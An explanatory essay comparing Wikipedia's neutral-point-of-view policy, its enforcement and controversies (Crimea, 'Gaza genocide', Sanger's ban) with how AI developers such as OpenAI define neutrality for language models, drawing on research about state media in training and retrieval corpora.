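# Neutral point of view for language models when the sources are contested

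## Sources, corpora and the different meanings of neutrality

A neutral account of a dispute describes it without taking part in it. Encyclopedias have long aimed at this, and Wikipedia made it a written policy, the neutral point of view (NPOV), which requires every article to reflect the views published in reliable sources. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now publish similar rules. Both kinds of rule depend on existing text. Governments and other interested parties can add to that text or remove some of it, so the same rule can produce a different answer a year later.

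Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, when it organised a referendum there and declared the territory its own, but most countries still regard it as Ukrainian. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares single factual statements extracted from Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled media. In English, Russian outlets write that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets write that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Russian reports on the referendum give the turnout and a 96 to 97% vote for joining Russia, while Ukrainian ones describe a vote under pressure from the Russian military. Russian articles give the Crimean leader Sergey Aksyonov his official title, while Ukrainian ones say he heads a "puppet government". Much of the difference comes more from selection than from falsehood, and someone who read only one set of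 articles would find a coherent story and have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Anyone who calls a summary of this dispute neutral is therefore comparing it with a source baseline, meaning the set of available sources and their proportions. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by staff of the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, warns researchers that no "neutral" body of knowledge exists to serve as the baseline, so they have to choose one and defend the choice.

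### Two routes from text to answer

Text about Crimea can reach a chatbot's answer either from the body of text, or corpus, that the model learned from or from one that it searches when it answers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, after each wrong prediction, and the weights come to reflect a blend of the whole corpus. Developers build many of these corpora from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. State media text is likely to be included because it tends to be free, plentiful and open to crawlers.

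The other route is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model to answer from. The choice of documents matters a good deal. In the state-media study, Li, Haider and their co-authors put multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories to four now-old models and varied only the documents that the system searched. Passages from Wikipedia brought the models' English answers closer to the reference answers in seven of eight settings. State media pushed them further away in eight of sixteen settings and brought them closer in two. The reference answers also came from Wikipedia, so this comparison is partly circular. A second result does not have this problem. For every model, answers in different languages agreed more when the system searched the media of all the claimant states together than when it searched only the state media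 in the language of each question.

An operator who decides that an outlet is unreliable can remove its domain from a retrieval index, and the next answer will not draw on it. Removing the outlet's articles from a trained model is harder. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that no identifiable part of a model's weights holds a given article, so nobody can find and delete it. A developer can exclude a web domain before training begins. Afterwards, the dependable method is to train a new model without the domain, which is often prohibitively expensive. Even the new model may produce something close to the excluded text, because it generalises from the remaining data. Output filters cost less but cannot catch everything.

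Copies of a text make its influence on a model harder to remove. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, trained a language model on question-and-answer pairs that included paraphrases of one another, then applied several methods for making the model forget a chosen pair. Most of the methods failed to remove the pair's influence while its paraphrases stayed in the training set. In their tests on image models, even retraining from scratch fell short for the same reason. They built the text dataset for the experiment, and it differs from web-scale news, but a wire story that dozens of sites reprint with small changes has much the same structure. Reprints also weaken the easy remedy for retrieval, which is to block a domain, because another domain may carry the same story.

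A clean retrieval index helps, but a model's training still affects how it uses the documents it retrieves. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, found that models can interpret the same documents selectively, in line with the position they already favour.

The training corpus affects a model's answers, but its national origin is a poor guide to what those answers will be. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared four freely downloadable models with a common base, some of which had been further trained for Ukrainian or Russian users. On wartime narratives that included Crimea, a Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when the question was in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly.

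### Four meanings, four answers on Crimea

People who want a neutral answer about Crimea may want different things. The simplest is for the chatbot to decline to take a side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, distinguish refusal from avoidance, where the model offers something related that does not answer the question. Asked about Crimea's status, for example, it might say that Crimea is a peninsula on the Black Sea with some 2.4 million inhabitants. A developer can apply a policy of not taking sides evenly, but the user learns almost nothing. Fisher and her co-authors also argue that inaction favours the stronger party, which in Crimea would be Russia. Even a true statement such as "Russia has administered Crimea since 2014" can seem to favour one side, since many Ukrainians would take it as acceptance of Russian rule.

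Someone else may want equal space for each side, with one paragraph on Russia's historical ties to the peninsula and the referendum, and another on Ukraine's internationally recognised borders and the presence of Russian forces. There is decent evidence that people like this format. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality by how much each group approves of an answer. An answer is excluded if another would please one group more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap in approval between the groups. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 policy issues. The answer that met the definition most often gave each side one short paragraph and closed with a sentence on reasonable disagreement. Its approval differed between the sides by less than 5% on average, and was less than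 10% lower than approval of an answer that argued the participant's own side.

But they chose only disputes over values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. The dispute over Crimea involves both. Equal paragraphs work well enough for the question of whether Ukraine should give up the peninsula for the sake of peace, which is about values. But on the factual question of whether Russian soldiers were in Crimea on the day of the vote, they would create false balance, which means presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equals.

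The meaning of neutrality closest to Wikipedia's is giving each view space in proportion to its support in the sources. If most reliable sources describe Crimea as Ukrainian territory under Russian occupation, the answer does so too, and it reports the Russian position more briefly and attributes it to Russia. The answer can still cite the Kremlin for that position because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, a government source can be biased and still be highly reliable on what that government's position is.

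Finally, neutrality can mean fidelity to the evidence. A writer then relies on what happened and what the documents contain, even if nine articles in ten say "rejoined". *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) quotes one such document, a United Nations resolution under which the referendum of 16 March 2014 has "no validity" and states should not recognise any change of status based on it. A faithful answer would state that Russia holds Crimea, that it annexed the peninsula after a vote under military control, and that the resolution rejects the vote as a basis for the change.

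Fidelity to evidence is the most attractive of the four and probably the hardest to apply. Neither a volunteer editor nor a language model can inspect the ballot boxes of 2014, so nearly all of their evidence is somebody's report, and they still have to judge sources. Fidelity to evidence does help when a primary document survives and anyone can check it. Otherwise it depends on the same baseline as proportional space, though less openly.

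### Which sources count, and how much

Under the proportional meaning, somebody has to decide which sources count and how to weigh them. Rhododendrites (2025), a Wikipedia editor, describes the policy similarly in the essay *With Grokipedia, top-down control of knowledge is new again*, as moving the argument away from truth itself and towards which sources to choose and how to use them. In a formula much cruder than anything a good editor does, a view's share of space is the total weight of the admitted sources that support it, divided by the total weight of all admitted sources.

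Summaries of the Crimea material can all be proportional and still differ widely, depending on which sources are included and how they are counted. A summariser who weighted the English-language articles of both states' controlled media by volume would write "rejoined" almost throughout. The Russian collection has 215,984 articles and the Ukrainian one 4,066, and Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99% of the statements in most of the ten Crimea topics that Li and colleagues identified in this text. If the summariser used the articles in Russian and Ukrainian instead, the Russian share of statements about the referendum would fall to 64.6%. If the summariser kept the English articles but counted each government once, the two wordings would get equal weight.

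Someone who wants "rejoined" to win can therefore succeed without corrupting how the sources are weighed. They can publish more, get the other side's sources disqualified, or take over the group that decides which sources are reliable. The summariser can then follow the rule perfectly and still produce the result the attacker wanted. Independent news sites also shift the proportions, without any attacker, when they block web crawlers.

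Admitting only scholarly sources may not solve the problem. *Science vs Propaganda* (2024) reports that in Scopus, a large index of academic publications, 625 of the 633 records for the Crimean city of Sevastopol in 2023 placed it in the Russian Federation. For Donetsk, which Russia claimed to annex only in 2022, the proportion rose from 10% to 65% in one year. An address line is not a finding about sovereignty, and a careful editor would give it no weight, but a program that counts how often a city's name appears beside a country's name would include it.

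When a summary looks slanted, the fault may lie in news organisations' choice of what to cover or in editors' choice among the resulting sources. Johnson and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish these two biases. The remedies differ, because even better editors cannot cite reporting that nobody published.

### What an encyclopedia has and a chatbot lacks

Developers set out their rules on neutrality in a model specification, a published statement of how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A specification covers how the model should handle a contested question, for example, but it does not determine what the corpus contains, and the model can fail to follow it.

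Wikipedia's editors break its rules too, but every article has a public edit history and a talk page where editors argue over it. Johnson and colleagues give the example of an editor who deletes a passage about a controversy. The deletion looks like bias in isolation, but the talk page may show that the editors were moving the passage into a separate, fuller article. They also cite research in which slanted articles attracted editors with opposing views and grew more moderate as the edits accumulated. A chatbot's answer has no such public record. The user may get links to some of the retrieved pages, but nothing comparable for what came from the model's weights, and no second editor corrects the answer.

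There is also no single text to fix, because each user gets a separate answer. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), GPT-4 answered "Russia" when asked in Russian who owns Crimea, and "Ukraine" when asked in Ukrainian. When instructed to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it answered "Ukraine" in both languages. More recent models' answers seem to differ between languages by degree. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), Chupilkin had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war, four of them on Crimea, in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully with the Ukrainian statements) to 100 (fully with the Russian ones), the average was −70.49 in Ukrainian, −44.97 in Russian, and below zero in every language. Some of the gap between languages may come from the translations, which only software had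 checked, and Chupilkin did not trace the gap to particular training texts.

Chatbot answers can vary by session as well as by language. Kamińska and Klynina cite an earlier audit of commercial chatbots in which the same query about the war could get an accurate answer in one session and a false one in another. A Ukrainian who objects to a sentence about Crimea on Wikipedia can look up who wrote it and when, and can change it or argue on the talk page. But if a chatbot gave somebody in Moscow an objectionable answer, the Ukrainian would have to find out about it before they could object.

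## How Wikipedia defines and enforces a neutral point of view

An editor who objects to a sentence about Crimea can change it, but the change will last only if other editors accept it. They judge it under the NPOV policy, which contains several instructions, and many disputes are about which instruction applies to the sentence.

When reliable sources agree on a fact and nobody seriously contests it, editors state it outright, in what Wikipedians call "Wikipedia's voice". Writing that a particular newspaper believes the sky is blue would suggest a dispute where there is none. Editors must attribute opinions to a named source. For example, an article may report that a certain coach considers a footballer the best in history, but it may not assert this itself. Editors must also attribute factual claims when reliable sources seriously conflict over them. In practice, whether a statement needs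 attribution therefore depends on whether it is contested, even if the question has a definite true answer.

The policy's due weight rule gives each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources. Popularity with the public or with editors does not count, so a belief held by half a country's voters may get one sentence if few reliable publications support it. Jimmy Wales, who launched Wikipedia with Larry Sanger in 2001, suggested a rough test in a 2003 mailing-list post that the policy still paraphrases. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and an editor should be able to name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. A view held by only a tiny minority does not belong in the encyclopedia, even if it is true and the editor can prove it, except perhaps in an article about that view. For this reason, the article on the Earth does not mention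 people who believe today that the Earth is flat.

An editor can add weight to a view by giving it more words, putting it first, describing it in more detail or illustrating it. The policy's example of false balance is a sentence that pairs the Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal's account of the Holocaust with David Irving's denial of it.

### Verifiability and original research

Two companion policies, verifiability and no original research, limit the material that editors can use. Under verifiability, readers must be able to check each claim against a published reliable source. A draft article in The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write about the project, quotes the policy as requiring a published source even when an editor is sure that something is true. Quotations need a citation beside them, as does anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. The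 ban on original research stops editors from publishing their own theories on Wikipedia or drawing their own conclusions from primary documents.

Without these rules, editors could easily evade NPOV by inventing a view and then demanding space for it, or by combining genuine documents into an argument that no historian has made. The rules also mean that editors can knowingly leave an error in place for a while. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger recalls that Wales's birth certificate gave the wrong date of birth, and that editors would not correct the date on his mother's word.

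*Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* (Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones, 2025) recounts a more serious case from the Italian Wikipedia. For eighteen years the encyclopedia had an article on a 1947 incident in which communist militants supposedly prevented a train of Italian refugees from stopping at Bologna. In October 2025 a fact-checking collective called Nicoletta Bourbaki published a long analysis of the article. Its members had found no trace of such a protest in the local police and prefecture archives, but did find a newspaper report from the same week that about 2,200 refugees had stopped there and received food. The Wikipedia article also contained quotations taken out of context and three photographs of other events, including one of a Holocaust train.

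An editor working alone could not have used what they found in those archives. After the collective published, editors removed the photographs and began rewriting the article, then had to argue over whether a graduate thesis was a good enough source for the new version. The rules eventually worked, but nobody had applied them to that page earlier, even though they had been in force for nearly all of the eighteen years.

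### From taking no side to proportion

*A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) dates the first neutral point of view policy to February 2001, which makes it the oldest policy on English Wikipedia. In an early version of the policy, Wales advised contributors to "write about what people believe, rather than what is so". The expanded text that followed explains that two people who disagree about whether something is true can keep changing each other's text forever, but they can stop if both agree to describe the dispute without settling it.

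Sanger drafted much of that expanded text and dates his last draft to January 2002. Articles had to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" without hinting that one side was right. He still thinks this is all neutrality means, and that a reader should be unable to tell what the writers think. In his view, the present policy contradicts this because it lets editors take a side on a hotly debated question and call the result neutral.

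Sanger is partly right that the policy has changed. Editors were originally supposed to describe every position sympathetically, as if it were at least plausible, whereas today they must clearly label a fringe view as one. They may also state the majority view as fact when only unreliable sources dissent. But the early policy already required editors to cover views in proportion to their support "among experts on the subject, or among the concerned parties", so minority views did not need as much description as popular ones. According to the same page, neutrality did not mean giving repugnant views "equal validity", a phrase that Sanger now attributes to ideological journalists.

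The group whose opinions count changed more. In the early text, the "concerned parties" to a territorial dispute would include both governments and the people who live in the territory. Under the current rule, a government's position matters to the extent that reliable publications report it or agree with it. The early text also allowed editors to assert facts plainly, and it defined facts as information "about which there is no serious dispute". Even then, somebody had to decide which disputes were serious. Editors now do this largely by deciding which sources are reliable, and they record many of those decisions.

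### An example with twenty sources

Suppose a bridge has collapsed and twenty writers have published reliable accounts of why. Fifteen blame the design, four blame poor maintenance, and one blames sabotage.

All twenty sources agree on the day the bridge fell and that nine people died, so an editor can state both as fact. Four reliable sources disagree with the rest about the cause, which is a serious conflict. The editor therefore attributes the design explanation to the engineers who support it and gives it most of the space, then attributes the maintenance explanation more briefly to its own supporters. Three paragraphs for design and one for maintenance would be about right. Giving both equal space would be false balance, and leaving out maintenance would suppress a significant minority view.

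Whether to include the sabotage theory is a matter of judgement. If the only writer who supports it led the official inquiry, the theory probably deserves a sentence with the writer's name. If the writer is an engineer of no particular standing whom none of the others mention, an editor may omit the theory.

The editor also has to be careful with the word "most", because the policy requires a published survey to support a claim like "most people think". The editor can reasonably count the accounts to divide the space among them, but writing "most experts blame the design" based only on that count comes close to original research.

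Now suppose editors elsewhere on Wikipedia rule five of the fifteen design accounts unreliable. Design then has ten of the remaining fifteen accounts, and maintenance's share rises from a fifth to more than a quarter, even though nobody has learned anything new about the bridge.

| Accounts that editors admit | Design | Maintenance | Sabotage | What an editor may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 75% | 20% | 5% | Attribute both main explanations, with design first and longest |
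| Without 5 of the design accounts | 67% | 27% | 7% | The same, with more room for maintenance |
| Without the 4 maintenance accounts | 94% | 0% | 6% | Argue for stating the design fault as plain fact |

No editor calculates percentages like these, and a thorough book should count for more than a short news item. Still, the table shows that suppressing a minority view requires disqualifying fewer sources than displacing a majority view. Disqualifying four accounts would be enough to turn the design theory from an attributed opinion into a stated fact, whereas the maintenance theory would draw level only if eleven were disqualified.

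Under Wikipedia's sourcing guideline, copies of a source add little weight. If five of the design accounts were newspaper reprints of a single agency report, editors should treat them as one source, which would leave design with eleven of sixteen accounts. This protects against mass publishing, but only if someone notices that the texts have a common origin.

### How editors enforce the rule

Most enforcement is informal. One editor changes a sentence, another changes it back, and they argue on the article's talk page. If they can't agree, either can open a request for comment, which invites the whole community to discuss a specific question. An uninvolved editor then closes the discussion and writes down the consensus. In principle, the closer weighs the arguments according to Wikipedia's policies rather than counting votes.

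The process is open to everyone, but relatively few people use it. In The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026), Lodewijk, a Dutch editor who also researches online deliberation, writes that 150 participants is a respectable turnout on English Wikipedia. He thinks research supports a fairly high opinion of how Wikipedians argue, but he objects to the format, in which people propose a text, amend it, try to change one another's minds and vote on it more or less at the same time. This produces an enormous thread that favours people with time to read it. It also favours existing policy. In August 2026, an administrator closed a discussion in which 74 people had made 163 comments on the requirements for two levels of trusted account (The Signpost, 2026). They changed only the date from which the software starts counting, and the administrator noted that participants had offered little evidence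 for doing more.

Editors take recurring problems to noticeboards, each a central discussion page for one kind of dispute. One noticeboard covers the reliability of sources. When the same publication keeps coming up, editors add it to a colour-coded list of "perennial sources" with a summary of past discussions. Editors may rate a publication as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between, and the rating can differ by subject.

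Deprecation goes further. An editor who tries to cite a deprecated source normally sees a warning, and others may remove the citation. In February 2017 editors closed a request for comment on the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, by ruling it generally unreliable on the grounds of poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. Editors can still cite the newspaper in a few cases, such as for what it has said about itself.

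The list saves volunteers from having the same argument on thousands of talk pages, but it also concentrates a lot of influence at the noticeboard. The people who discuss a newspaper's record there may never have heard of the bridge, yet their decision changes what editors can write about it. Anyone who wants to alter many articles at once will achieve more at the noticeboard than by editing each article.

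Some subjects have extra restrictions. Only "extended confirmed" users can edit articles about the Arab–Israeli conflict, which normally means an account at least 30 days old with 500 edits. Administrators can also ban an editor from a contentious topic like this one without a long community discussion. A campaigner can still create a hundred accounts, but each would need 500 edits before it could edit these articles, and those edits would be on record.

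The Arbitration Committee, a group of volunteers whom editors elect, is Wikipedia's highest body for resolving disputes. It hears disputes that nothing else has resved and can ban people from a subject or from the site, but it rules only on conduct, not content. Editors decide by consensus whether a sentence is neutral, and a later discussion may overturn their decision.

### The dispute over "Gaza genocide"

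In late 2025 Wales himself objected to this arrangement. A Wikipedia editor had created an article in December 2023 titled "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Administrators soon restricted editing to extended confirmed users. In 2024, after long discussion, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide". Ynet's *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide* reported that supporters of the new title cited Holocaust historians, genocide scholars and legal experts, and said that these amounted to a broad academic consensus. Ynet, an Israeli news site, described the discussion as biased against Israel and dismissive of opposing views. Editors later rejected four further requests to change the title.

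By November 2025 the "Gaza genocide" article opened by describing, without attribution, the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" (quoted in Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality*, 2025). On 2 November Wales wrote on the talk page that this broke the policy. He argued that the accusation of genocide is highly contested and that editors must attribute contested claims, but the opening made the claim in Wikipedia's voice. He added that editor consensus cannot override NPOV. According to Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page*, he suggested an opening saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. He also wanted the article to separate the events and the death toll from the legal label.

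The first editor to reply, Bluethricecreamman, thought it unfair to suggest that people had been careless with one of the site's most debated articles. The editor said that dozens of hours of discussion and many requests for comment had gone into the text, and that it represented the latest consensus, which could still change. Another editor, Hemiauchenia, asked why Wikipedia should give the United Nations and human rights scholars, whom Hemiauchenia considered largely impartial, the same weight as obviously partisan governments and commentators. Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands." He said that major governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the matter, and that an encyclopedia's job was to document that debate.

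Both sides can cite the policy. Wales relies on the instruction not to state seriously contested claims as fact. Genocide is a legal category that requires proof of intent, and no international court had ruled on the merits when he wrote. The opening could have attributed the claim without hiding the strength of the accusation, because a few sentences later the article already named a UN commission of inquiry, human rights groups and numerous scholars who had concluded that it was genocide. His argument that NPOV is non-negotiable is weaker. Editors may not agree to abandon neutrality, but these editors were disagreeing with him about what neutrality required, and on Wikipedia only a consensus of editors can settle that.

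The editors rely on due weight and on the instruction not to present facts as opinions. In their view, expert sources had largely come to agree, and the remaining dissent came mainly from parties to the conflict and their allies. A government's denial is poor evidence on whether the accusation is correct. Wales's suggested sentence also fell short of the policy because it did not show how support was divided. However, a consensus among genocide scholars does not rule out dissent by other legal experts, and the editors' case depends on there being little of it in reliable publications.

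The disagreement is mostly about which sources to count. If they include governments and general commentators, the claim is clearly contested and needs attribution. If they are mainly scholarly and investigative works, whether it needs attribution depends on how many of them dissent, and a published survey of the literature could help settle that. The early policy, which referred to "concerned parties", would have supported Wales's position better than the current one does.

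Others attacked the people involved. CAIR (2025), a Muslim advocacy group in the United States, called Wales unfit to comment, citing his declared support for Israel and a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University. Neither fact affects whether the opening needed attribution. Some news outlets wrongly reported that Wales had locked the page. Bri and colleagues point out that another user had done so on 28 October, five days before Wales posted, and that Wales had not been an administrator for some time. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, described him as one of hundreds of thousands of editors.

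The Signpost draft gives the fullest account of the exchange, though Wales warned that it might misrepresent his views. It reproduces the article's opening as it stood about a month later, still asserting the genocide in Wikipedia's voice. Wales, the site's most famous editor, had not been able to change the wording despite international press coverage of his complaint.

### The charge of political slant

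Sanger thinks a rule that ranks publications in advance will favour one worldview, however fairly editors apply it, because people with different worldviews disagree about which publications to trust. He calls the favoured worldview "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive", and sees it in the publications that the perennial sources list marks as reliable.

Sanger's examples vary in strength, and one of the better ones is the origin of the COVID-19 virus. He writes that Wikipedia at first banned mention of a laboratory leak in its articles or called it a conspiracy theory, and that in June 2025 the main article still described it as unsupported by evidence. He says mainstream scientists had come to find a leak highly plausible though unproven. That is his reading of a disputed literature, but the risk he describes is real. If the outlets that first take a theory seriously are not on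 the list, editors will be slow to see that opinion has changed.

Members of the US Congress have made similar complaints. In August 2025 two House Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation as part of an investigation into bias on the site. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) objected to their request for information about volunteers' identities and argued that the First Amendment gives Congress no authority over a private website's editorial decisions. Senator Ted Cruz criticised the source list in a letter that October, contrasting its favourable ratings of CNN and MSNBC with its low rating of Fox News on politics.

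The constitutional objection is a good answer to the investigation, but it doesn't address the accusation of bias. A more direct reply is that editors rate a publication on its fact-checking and corrections, and a partisan source with a good record remains usable. The *Daily Mail* lost its standing for fabrication, and its politics were not among the stated reasons. If conservative outlets have worse records on average, an even-handed test will exclude more of them, so a lopsided list does not by itself prove bias. To show bias, critics would need pairs of outlets with similar error rates and different ratings, which neither Sanger's description of the list nor Cruz's contrast provides. A study of such pairs would be worthwhile, and it could come out either way.

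Sanger's remedy has its own problems. He would admit a very wide range of sources, including some blogs and social media posts, attribute disputed claims to whoever made them, and generally give competing views about equal space. In the bridge example, sabotage would get a third of the article on the basis of one account. Attribution would at least show readers who was making the claim. But a government could get its version of an event onto Wikipedia by publishing it just once, and if all the other sources shared one view, that version would get about as much space as all of them combined. When there are many opinions, Sanger does allow dividing space by level of support, which he calls an imperfect solution and which is more or less the rule he wants to replace.

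In 2026 he tried to organise support for changing the rules through a proposed "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", and on 22 June the community banned him from Wikipedia. According to the closing statement, reprinted in The Signpost, the reasons were that he had canvassed for support outside the site, where he had about 90,000 followers on X, and that he was not there to build an encyclopedia. Many editors also believed that he had called for exposing anonymous users. Ban discussions should stay open for at least 72 hours, but 404 Media reported that an administrator banned him too early, and that he was briefly unbanned, then banned again when the time was up.

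Critics took the ban as proof that Wikipedia does not tolerate dissent. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first year, replied in Techdirt that the draft project was not itself grounds for a ban, and that the existing rules allow balanced articles on controversial subjects if someone is willing to do the research and work with others. She has a point about the rules, but the work is slow and unpaid, and people who feel that the source list excludes their side have little reason to do it.

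### Whether reliability can be settled

Heather Ford, a communications professor who once sat on the Foundation's advisory board, makes an academic version of the criticism without alleging a partisan plot. She argues in UTS's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* that people can reasonably dispute both which sources are reliable and what the consensus among them is. Two careful editors could count the views in the same sources differently. If three of the fifteen writers who blame the bridge's design say only that it "may have contributed", an editor has to decide whether to count them with the other twelve.

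Ford was responding to draft guidance that the Foundation issued in 2025 for researchers who study Wikipedia's neutrality. She objected that it treated Wikipedia's definition as the only valid one, assumed that articles become more neutral with time, and neglected politics and state influence. Articles can get worse when organised groups take an interest in them, as happened when nationalists captured the Croatian edition. The Institute of Network Cultures' *How to Study Wikipedia’s Neutrality* (2025) also criticised the draft for advising researchers on where to look. Ford notes that the Foundation influences such research because it awards funding and controls access to internal data.

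Johnson and colleagues concede an important part of this in the guide they published that October, where they ask researchers to choose a baseline and defend the choice. Ford still thinks some ways of representing reality are better than others, and she wants outsiders to be free to say when Wikipedia has picked a worse one. Wikipedia's strongest reply to her is probably its public archive, where editors have to give their reasons for a rating under a name that others can follow from one discussion to the next. Anyone can reopen the question with new evidence. The ratings can be wrong, but a critic can find the step where editors made the mistake.

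### A common standard for every edition

All of this describes English Wikipedia. Each of the more than 300 language editions makes its own policies, and many small ones have no written neutrality policy or just link to the English one, which is long and assumes a large community. In March 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a working group of editors, trustees, researchers and advisers to explore common standards. JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB noted in *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies* that the Foundation had never before tried to lead a review of a core content policy across all languages. JPxG asked whether the standards would be compulsory, but the staff member who replied did not answer that part of the question. One reader, Ita140188, objected that the editions protect one another by being independent, and that central control would give anyone who wanted to influence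 Wikipedia a single institution to capture.

By August 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation had published the guidance that Ford criticised and an analysis of neutrality policies across Wikipedia's editions. When its leaders reported this, they also promised a proposal for common standards and a method for assessing how well the neutrality principle works on contentious subjects (Wikimedia Foundation, 2025).

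The proposal appeared in June 2026. Risker, who took part in the group's work, explained it to English Wikipedia's editors. The proposal is a few sentences long, so that small communities can translate it easily. Under it, articles should be impartial and objective and should reflect "the range of knowledge available in reliable published sources". Neither consensus nor any other policy can override this. Every edition is expected to comply and is encouraged to write a policy, provide guidelines or refer to the standard. English Wikipedia would not have to change anything.

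The text does not cover proportion, attribution or false balance. An article on the bridge that gave equal space to design, maintenance and sabotage would arguably meet the standard, because it would reflect the range of published knowledge, but it would break the English policy. The word "objective" is also an odd choice, because the early policy expressly avoided claiming that objectivity exists. Editors of small editions may well prefer a short text to a thorough one they cannot use. But the proposal does not say who decides whether an edition complies, so a group that controlled one could adopt the standard and carry on as before.

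ToBeFree, commenting under Risker's article, raised the related objection that consensus often ends up as a vote, that different editions will vote differently, and that a global policy would still rely on the editions' consensus to apply it. The discussion was due to close on 15 July 2026, and the Foundation does not appear to have announced a result since.

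## How OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government define neutrality for models

A common standard for Wikipedia's editions needs the agreement of hundreds of volunteer communities, but a company that makes a chatbot can write one rule on its own, train a model to follow it and apply it in every language the model can use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its rules as the Model Spec since May 2024. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released a long constitution in January 2026. Between those dates, the US government set conditions for the models it buys.

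### OpenAI's objectivity clause

When OpenAI announced the first Model Spec, "Assume an objective point of view" was one of ten default behaviours. The version of 27 October 2025 divides questions by type (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. It should answer a question about whether euthanasia should be legal by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. A few moral questions are exceptions, and the model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

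Many hard disputes do not fit into one type. The Wikipedia editors who argued over the title "Gaza genocide" presumably all thought genocide was wrong, but they disagreed about whether the war in Gaza was one. That is a question of fact and law, and OpenAI tells the model to rely on reliable sources for such questions.

OpenAI says that on topics with several perspectives, its model should describe the significant views, particularly those that reliable sources support, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is close to Wikipedia's due weight, but Wikipedia measures only a view's prominence in reliable sources, while OpenAI uses two measures and does not specify whose acceptance counts. Suppose that 60% of a country's voters believe an election was stolen, while every court and auditor who examined the count found it sound. The evidence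 would justify giving the voters' belief a sentence or two, but its level of acceptance would justify more than half the answer if public opinion counts. A sensible reader would probably go by the evidence, though the wording also allows the other reading.

OpenAI also wants the model to present the strongest arguments for each position. Wikipedia's ban on original research often prevents its editors from doing this. A model can invent a better case for a position than its supporters ever made, which helps a user who wants to understand the other side but can also make a view with poor published support look better in a chatbot's answer than in the literature.

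The rule on wording resembles Wikipedia's rule on attribution. On sensitive topics, the model should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing a specific source. It could write that the Kremlin describes Crimea as having "rejoined" Russia, but it should not use that word in its own voice.

OpenAI also warns against false neutrality. If a question has no valid opposing perspective, the model should answer it plainly. In one example of a bad answer, the model is asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports and calls this a complex question. For a question such as whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, the recommended answer gives one paragraph to each side. Between these two cases, someone has to decide whether an opposing view is valid, much as Wikipedia's editors have to decide whether a dispute is serious.

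OpenAI has revised the document since October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and the revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Neither entry lists a change to the objectivity clause, though both mention unspecified minor edits. The clarification about premises is relevant to contested history because a question such as "Why did Crimea rejoin Russia?" contains one side's claim.

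### How the wording changed after May 2024

The first Model Spec already used some of Wikipedia's vocabulary. It required the model to describe "significant perspectives, particularly those supported by reliable sources". The same clause required the model not to overemphasise opinions that "lack substantial backing", which is the idea of "undue weight" without the phrase.

| Subject | May 2024 | October 2025 |
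|---|---|---|
| Sources | Favours perspectives with support in "reliable sources" | Keeps the phrase and adds citations where appropriate |
| Space for each view | Follows the "level of support" | Proportionate to acceptance and evidential support |
| Wording | Avoids "biased or loaded terms" unless quoted or attributed | Avoids "subjective terms" unless quoted or cited |
| Moral questions | No general rule, but an example condemns genocide | No stance, except on fundamental human rights violations |
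| Sensitive topics | Presents the significant perspectives | The same, and refusing to discuss a topic counts as pushing an agenda |

OpenAI kept "reliable sources" and replaced the warning about overemphasis with an explicit rule of proportion, which brings the later text closer to Wikipedia's policy in one respect. In a commentary on the clause, OpenAI describes the core idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance", a description that would also fit Wikipedia's policy.

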